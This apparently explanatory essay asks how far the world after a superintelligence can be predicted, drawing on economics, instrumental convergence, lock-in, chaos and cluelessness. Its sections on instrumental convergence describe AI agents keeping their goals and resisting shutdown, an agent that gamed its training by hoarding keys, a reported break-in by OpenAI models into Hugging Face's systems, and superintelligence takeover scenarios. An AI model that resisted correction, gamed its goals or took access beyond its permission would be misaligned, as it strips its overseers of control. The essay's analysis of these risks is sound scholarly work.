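For many other useful problems, nobody knows where the limit lies. An airline can easily check whether a proposed timetable works, but finding a good one may take a very long search. The P versus NP question is whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. If it is, and the method is practical, a superintelligence could find the best timetable and solve many other problems with little effort. If not, even a superintelligence would sometimes have to settle for an approximation. The question was still open in December 2026, according to Quanta Magazine's *Dual proofs of the longstanding 'VP versus VNP' conjecture*.

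Gregory Benford had also appealed to the laws of the universe, and Vinge replied that some barriers people regard as immutable may be misconceptions. This is a fair warning about physics, which depends on observation, but greater intelligence would not make a mathematical proof false.

A more serious weakness is that the laws of physics rule out very few of the outcomes people care about. They allow a world of contented humans, one of park benches and one with nobody in it. Nielsen admitted that his constraints were perhaps not very interesting, and was unsure whether anyone could say much about how social, political and economic institutions would evolve.

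### What competition would select

Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) is the most detailed attempt to describe those institutions. It describes a society of "ems", computer emulations of particular human brains accurate enough to think and act as the originals did.

Much of the book follows from the low cost of copying an em. Training a human lawyer takes many years, so lawyers are scarce and earn far more than it costs to feed them. Suppose a computer that can run an em lawyer costs $1 an hour and lawyers earn $50. Anyone who makes another copy gains $49 an hour, so people will keep making copies until the wage falls close to $1. Hanson expects that, because of competition, most ems will descend from a few hundred unusually productive people who are willing to live as copies and work most of the time. He also expects the em economy to double every month or so, and most ems to live crowded together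 in a few cities, partly because signals take time to travel.

Hanson's ems are human minds, many of them running very fast, so his book describes a world of weak superhumanity. Vinge's claim was mainly about strong superhumanity, and the book does little to refute it. Brain emulation also looks less likely to arrive before other kinds of advanced AI than it did in 2016. By late 2026 the most capable machines were AI models trained largely on human writing, and nobody had emulated a human brain. But people can copy those models too, so Hanson's argument about wages might also apply to them.

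The argument relies on competition, so it holds only while nobody has the power to stop that competition. A government could limit the number of copies, much as guilds once limited the number of bakers, and a single machine with no rivals could do the same.

Superior minds might also have an economic reason to trade with people. At the 1998 symposium, Sandberg cited the law of comparative advantage, by which two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Suppose that in an hour a machine can write 1,000 reports or bake 1,000 loaves, while a person can write one report or bake ten loaves. The machine gives up one report for each loaf it bakes, while the person gives up only a tenth of a report. If they trade at half a report per loaf, the person can bake ten loaves and exchange them for five reports instead of writing one. The machine gets ten loaves for five reports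 instead of the ten it would give up by baking them itself.

According to the law of comparative advantage, trade can benefit both sides, but it doesn't guarantee that either will earn enough to live on. Farm horses presumably kept a comparative advantage in something after tractors arrived, but their work no longer paid for their feed. The law also assumes that machines will trade with people rather than take their property.

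Humans and superintelligent machines might not want the same things. Nielsen observed that humans and bacteria both have a good claim to be the dominant species on Earth, depending on what "dominant" means. He thought superintelligent machines might likewise dominate a niche that people hardly use. Vinge found this plausible and suggested that superintelligences might prefer the surface of a neutron star, where data can move faster. But he feared that second- and third-rate superhumans might still be stuck in places where people live.

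### Goals that most agents would share

Economic reasoning works best when there are many competitors. Omohundro, in 2008, and Bostrom, in 2012, proposed a way to predict something about even a single superintelligence whose ultimate goal is unknown. They argued that, whatever an agent wants, it will usually benefit from staying in existence, keeping its present goals, becoming more intelligent, and acquiring technology and resources. For example, a machine cannot fetch coffee or prove theorems if it is switched off. Bostrom inferred that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue these things, an idea known as instrumental convergence.

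#### An agent with random desires

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow tests the idea on Sia, an imaginary superintelligence whose desires are chosen at random, so that every possible outcome is equally likely to appeal to it. When Sia has only two options, it is equally likely to prefer either, even if one involves gathering resources and the other dancing. But Gallow finds that some choices become more likely than others when there are more options or when one decision leads to another.

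Sia is somewhat more likely to choose an option that leaves less to chance. Suppose one option has a certain result, while two others are gambles, each a coin toss between two further results. The value of a gamble is an average, and averages tend to be middling, so the certain option is more often the best of the three, and also more often the worst. If the strengths of Sia's desires follow a bell curve, it will choose the certain option about 37% of the time and each gamble about 32%.

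Sia also tends to pick options that leave it more choices later. Suppose it can see ten prizes, one for each of the next ten days. Each day it can take that day's prize and end the game, or wait for the next. The first prize has a one in ten chance of being Sia's favourite, so Sia will wait on the first day 90% of the time.

For a similar reason, Sia will often keep its present desires. Suppose keeping them lets it choose between two results, while changing them leads to a third. If each of the three is equally likely to be the one Sia now wants most, it will keep its desires two times out of three.

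These tendencies are different from a desire to survive. Gallow imagines offering Sia a choice between a safe option that ends the game and a round of Russian roulette with a one in six chance of death. If Sia plays and survives, it gets the same choice again. If its desires are random, Sia is more likely to play, because playing can lead to more choices. An outcome can also be more likely than another and still be unlikely. People asked to name a number up to a billion may be more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they will probably say neither.

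#### When power is useful for any goal

The result may differ when an agent could gain very great power. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends a limited version of instrumental convergence. Whatever an agent wants, it would do at least as well by its own standards if it could bring about any outcome than if it could choose from only some of them, provided that it gives up nothing it values to get that power.

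Lesser kinds of power are harder to compare. An agent might have to choose between a large sum of money and the trust of a government. Each makes different things possible, and nobody can say which gives more power without knowing something about the agent's goals. Tarsney therefore concludes that instrumental convergence may often be of little use for predicting what an agent will do, but is more useful when the agent has a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. A superintelligence that no one could resist would be such an agent.

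#### From useful to catastrophic

The philosopher David Thorstad objects that people often treat three different claims as one. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, distinguishes them as follows:

- Goal Realization: certain things, such as power, would help a wide range of agents to achieve their goals.
- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of agents are likely to pursue those things.
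- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: they are likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

Thorstad writes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. Anyone who predicts a catastrophe therefore has to show that the agent does not care enough about other things to hold back. He adds that an agent with random desires is a poor guide to how machines will behave, because engineers do not choose goals at random.

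The usual reply is that engineers may fail to give a machine the goals they intend. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts that this happens. For example, engineers trained one program to open chests with keys, but in places with plenty of keys it collected keys and ignored the chests. He doubts, however, that such mistakes will lead to the extreme indifference that a catastrophe requires, because newer systems understand human morality much better. He told the language model GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

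What a model says in conversation is weak evidence of what it will do while pursuing a goal. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's computers because access was useful to them, which is a small example of Goal Pursuit in a modern system. The break-in was far from Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, and it does not show whether a more capable system would go further or hold back.

Instrumental convergence gives forecasters some reason to expect a superintelligence to protect its goals and keep its options open, but much less reason to be confident about what will happen to everyone else.

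### Whether the first superintelligence's values decide the outcome

Forecasters could make better predictions if Bostrom was right that the first superintelligence's values will shape the world. In 1998 he called this the "track hypothesis", because events that start on the course set by those values would follow it to the end. If the dominant value were pleasure, for example, the new minds would gradually rearrange all the matter they could reach to produce as much pleasure as possible. Bostrom also predicted that they would spread through space in an expanding sphere at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, which would let them reach a great deal of matter.

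The hypothesis requires that:

1. the people who build the first superintelligence determine its values, on purpose or by accident;
2. the superintelligence keeps those values; and
3. it becomes powerful enough to reshape the world to suit them.

In 1998 Bostrom was optimistic about the first requirement, writing that a superintelligence would have its creators' values unless someone made a serious mistake. He accepted that a machine could in principle want only to turn the universe into park benches, but he could not see why anyone would build it. By 2014, as Gallow recounts, Bostrom was worried that existential catastrophe might be the default outcome. If a machine might acquire goals by accident, forecasters can't work only from the values that influential people are likely to hold, which might make a fairly short list. They also have to consider accidental goals, and there is no obvious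 limit to what those could be.

Yudkowsky rejected the first two requirements at the same symposium. He thought that superintelligent minds would be better than people at working out the ultimate good and more likely to act on it, so the outcome would be the same whatever values their builders started with. He acknowledged that this depends on morality being a matter of truth, and that if it is not, he could be "suicidally wrong". He later abandoned the view. Bostrom thought it was a mistake to assume that any sufficiently intelligent being will rebel and take up a worthier goal.

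Researchers also disagree about whether a rational agent has to keep its goals. The usual argument that it does is that a machine whose goal is to make many paperclips can foresee that there will be fewer of them if it loses that goal, so it will guard against the change. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) argues that instrumental rationality requires agents to take suitable means to the goals they have, but not to keep those goals. Someone who wants to become a pianist should practise, but if they stop wanting to become one, they are not failing to pursue a goal they have.

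This reasoning is convincing when a goal fades on its own, but less so when an agent deliberately changes its goals. Someone who longs to be a pianist and takes a pill she knows will end the longing seems to be acting against a goal she still has. Even if taking the pill is not irrational, most people with such a longing would refuse it, and a forecaster cares about what agents will do, whether or not rationality requires it.

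Bostrom himself also pointed out that even if people knew which value would prevail, they might not be able to work out what the world would look like. For example, nobody knows which arrangement of matter contains the most pleasure, and nobody could imagine what life would be like for the beings who felt it. The track hypothesis may therefore support confident predictions in very general terms, but almost none about particulars.

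### Lock-in

If a superintelligence kept its values and no one could remove it, the distant future might be easier to predict than the next century is today. *AGI and Lock-in*, a 2022 report by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that artificial general intelligence would make it technically possible to preserve a detailed set of values and to build institutions that competently pursue them for millions, perhaps trillions, of years.

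Human institutions change partly because their members die and their successors reinterpret the rules. A digital mind need not die, and its owners can store many copies and compare them. Suppose each bit of a stored mind has a 1% chance of changing by accident between inspections. If there are three copies and each inspection resets the bit to the majority value, the chance of an uncorrected error in that bit is about 0.03%. With eleven copies, it is less than one in two billion. Frequent inspections and more copies could keep the record accurate for as long as the institution has energy and equipment.

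Storing a text faithfully would not be enough, because people can still disagree about its meaning, as judges do today over constitutions whose words have not changed. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman propose storing whole minds as well as documents. When a new question arose, the institution could restart an early copy of a mind that understood the original values, explain the situation and ask what it thought. But the explanation might influence the answer, and a mind from the distant past might lack the concepts the question requires.

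Even a small annual risk adds up over long periods. A government with a 1% chance of falling each year has only about one chance in 23,000 of lasting a thousand years. One with a yearly risk of one in a million has a 99.9% chance of lasting a thousand years and a 37% chance of lasting a million. Someone living just after a lock-in could therefore say with some confidence what sort of regime would exist in the distant future, even though someone living before it might have no idea which regime would win.

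Lock-in is possible only if the institution can defeat every threat, including rebellion by its own members. Even if it is possible, people might decide against it. Holden Karnofsky, who writes the blog Cold Takes, used the idea to argue that this may be the most important century in history, because what people do now could affect societies for billions of years. But in *Weak point in "most important century"*, he names lock-in as one of the weakest parts of that argument and calls his earlier discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy". At the time, he could cite only informal notes by Riedel, who later co-wrote the fuller report. That report makes lock-in look more feasible but does little to show how likely it is.

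### Chaos limits every mind

A more intelligent forecaster would predict further ahead than people can, but not without limit. AI Impacts demonstrates this with a simplified game of pinball, in which a ball bounces among three round disks on a flat, frictionless board. Each disk has a radius R of 2 cm, and the gap L between any two disks is 5 cm. Anyone who knew the ball's exact position and direction could work out its whole path with a ruler and compass.

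Nobody can know the position exactly, and each bounce magnifies the error:

1. Suppose that the ball's true path is a small distance d to one side of the predicted path.
2. The disk is curved, so the ball hits a part of its surface that faces in a slightly different direction. The difference is at least d/R, measured in radians.
3. A reflection doubles this difference, so the true and predicted paths now separate at an angle of at least 2d/R.
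4. By the time the ball has crossed the gap to the next disk, the paths are at least 2Ld/R apart.

Each bounce therefore multiplies the error by at least 2L/R, which is 5 for these disks. If the error at the start is only the width of an atom, about 10^−10 metres, then after 12 bounces it is

10^−10 × 5^12 ≈ 0.024 metres

This is 2.4 cm, more than the radius of a disk, so a ball that should hit the middle of the next disk might miss it completely. Better instruments cannot solve the problem because, under Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, fixing the ball's position more precisely would make its speed and direction less certain. The prediction would then fail after about the same number of bounces.

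In a chaotic system like this, even an enormous improvement in knowledge extends foresight only slightly. A person who knew the ball's position to within a tenth of a millimetre would lose track of it after about three bounces. A superintelligence with a million times the precision could predict only about nine more.

Skilled players still do much better than beginners at real pinball because, as AI Impacts explains, they avoid the parts of the board where the ball's motion is chaotic. They catch the ball on a flipper, then aim it up a ramp that scores points and returns it to them. A superior mind might make its surroundings predictable in a similar way. A working thermostat makes it easy to forecast the temperature inside a house on an afternoon ten years from now, even though nobody can forecast the temperature outside.

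Control of this kind could make a world predictable after a superintelligence had taken charge, but it would not help anyone predict how that superintelligence came to power. Several laboratories might be close to building one, each planning to give it different values, and the winner might depend on a storm that cut off the power or an illness that kept an engineer at home. If so, no mind, however intelligent, could have known the result decades earlier. A forecaster could at most have assigned each laboratory a probability of winning.

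### What total ignorance would imply

Probabilities are enough for many purposes. Nielsen's example was the 1996 American presidential election, which was partly predictable because Bill Clinton was much more likely to win than to lose. Physics, economics and shared goals all provide some knowledge of the world after the Singularity in the same way, by making some outcomes more likely than others.

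Denying this has an awkward consequence. Suppose a government can spend a sum of money on either AI safety research or a festival. The festival gives people pleasure now, worth 1 on some scale. A good outcome after the Singularity is worth 100 and a bad one 0. Total ignorance means treating the chance of a good outcome as the same whatever the government does, say 50%. The research is then worth 50 and the festival 51 (the same 50 plus 1 for the pleasure), so the government should hold the festival.

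This would be true however much the festival harmed the future, because under total ignorance nobody could know that it did any harm. Any act with a small benefit today would beat any act intended to help later. But if the research raised the chance of a good outcome from 50% to just 52%, it would be worth 52 and would be the better choice. People who claim total ignorance are therefore committed to deciding everything by its effects before the Singularity, which is not a neutral position on the future.

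However, an outcome can be unpredictable by Nielsen's test and still depend on what people do. Suppose the research gives a 60% chance of a good outcome and the festival gives a 40% chance. A bystander who cannot guess which the government will choose should put the chance at 50%, and so can't say whether things will go well or badly. Yet choosing the research over the festival would raise the chance of a good outcome by 20 percentage points. Conversely, if the chance were 90% whatever anyone did, people could predict the outcome but would have no reason to try to influence it.

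Bostrom's objection that the claim of unpredictability leaves people no reason to try to influence the outcome therefore applies only to the strongest form of the claim, in which people cannot know even how their own actions would change the odds. Sandberg likened the claim to an appeal to the will of God and thought that it encourages people who accept it to feel helpless, as if the Singularity were all-powerful and certain to happen.

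Vinge did not draw that conclusion himself. In 1993 he compared people to someone about to start an avalanche, who can choose where to push but may not know which push is best. In his 1998 replies, he wrote that if the transition turns out to be slow, thinking about what superhumans might be like will be a matter of life and death. He also described the situation he most wanted to avoid, in which two countries, each convinced that the first to build a superintelligence will win for good, spy on each other and take increasing risks in the last hours of the race. Anyone who thinks this outcome is more likely in an arms race than under a treaty already has a reason to prefer the treaty.

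#### When the considerations conflict

Not knowing which action is best is a more realistic problem than knowing nothing. *Cluelessness*, a 2016 paper by the philosopher Hilary Greaves, analyses this problem by distinguishing two cases. In the first, people have no reason to expect an act's distant effects to be good rather than bad. Leaving home a minute later could, through a long chain of accidents, cause a war in two hundred years, but it is just as likely to prevent one. These possibilities cancel out, so people can ignore them.

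Greaves calls a situation complex cluelessness when there are specific reasons for and against an action and they do not cancel out. Research on making AI safe might prevent a disaster, but it might also cause one by making AI more useful and speeding up the race to build it. Suppose that, after considering everything, a reasonable person could put the chance of a good outcome anywhere from 47% to 55% with the research, and at 50% without it. The person cannot tell from these figures whether the research is a good idea, despite knowing a lot about it.

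Complex cluelessness is a reason to find out more, not a general reason to ignore the future. Evidence about how safety research affects the race could narrow the range of probabilities until it lay wholly above or below 50%. But some ranges may remain wide however much people learn, and people would then have to choose without knowing whether they were helping. Evidence cannot narrow the range in the same way if the strongest form of Vinge's claim is true.

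#### What people can prepare

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse look for preparations that do not depend on a detailed forecast. Their 2025 paper, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argues that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a few years. People would then have to make many decisions in quick succession, some hard to reverse. They might face new weapons of mass destruction, rulers who use AI to make themselves impossible to remove, a race to claim resources in space, and digital beings whose interests may matter morally.

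MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that some decisions will come too early to leave to superintelligences, even though superintelligences will presumably be better at solving these problems. If a small group uses AI to seize power, wise advice from a later machine may be of no use to anyone outside the group. They therefore recommend starting now on safeguards against extreme concentrations of power, better ways for institutions to make decisions quickly, and rules for digital beings and for resources in space.

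Several of these measures require very little knowledge of the later world. Legislators do not need to know what a superintelligence will invent to decide that no one person may give it secret orders, just as the drafters of a constitution can limit a president's powers without knowing who will hold the office two centuries later. Rules for digital beings are harder to write in advance. If minds can merge and divide, as Vinge expected, a law that gives each of them one vote might be worse than no law, and legislators may do better to agree on who will decide the question than to settle it now.
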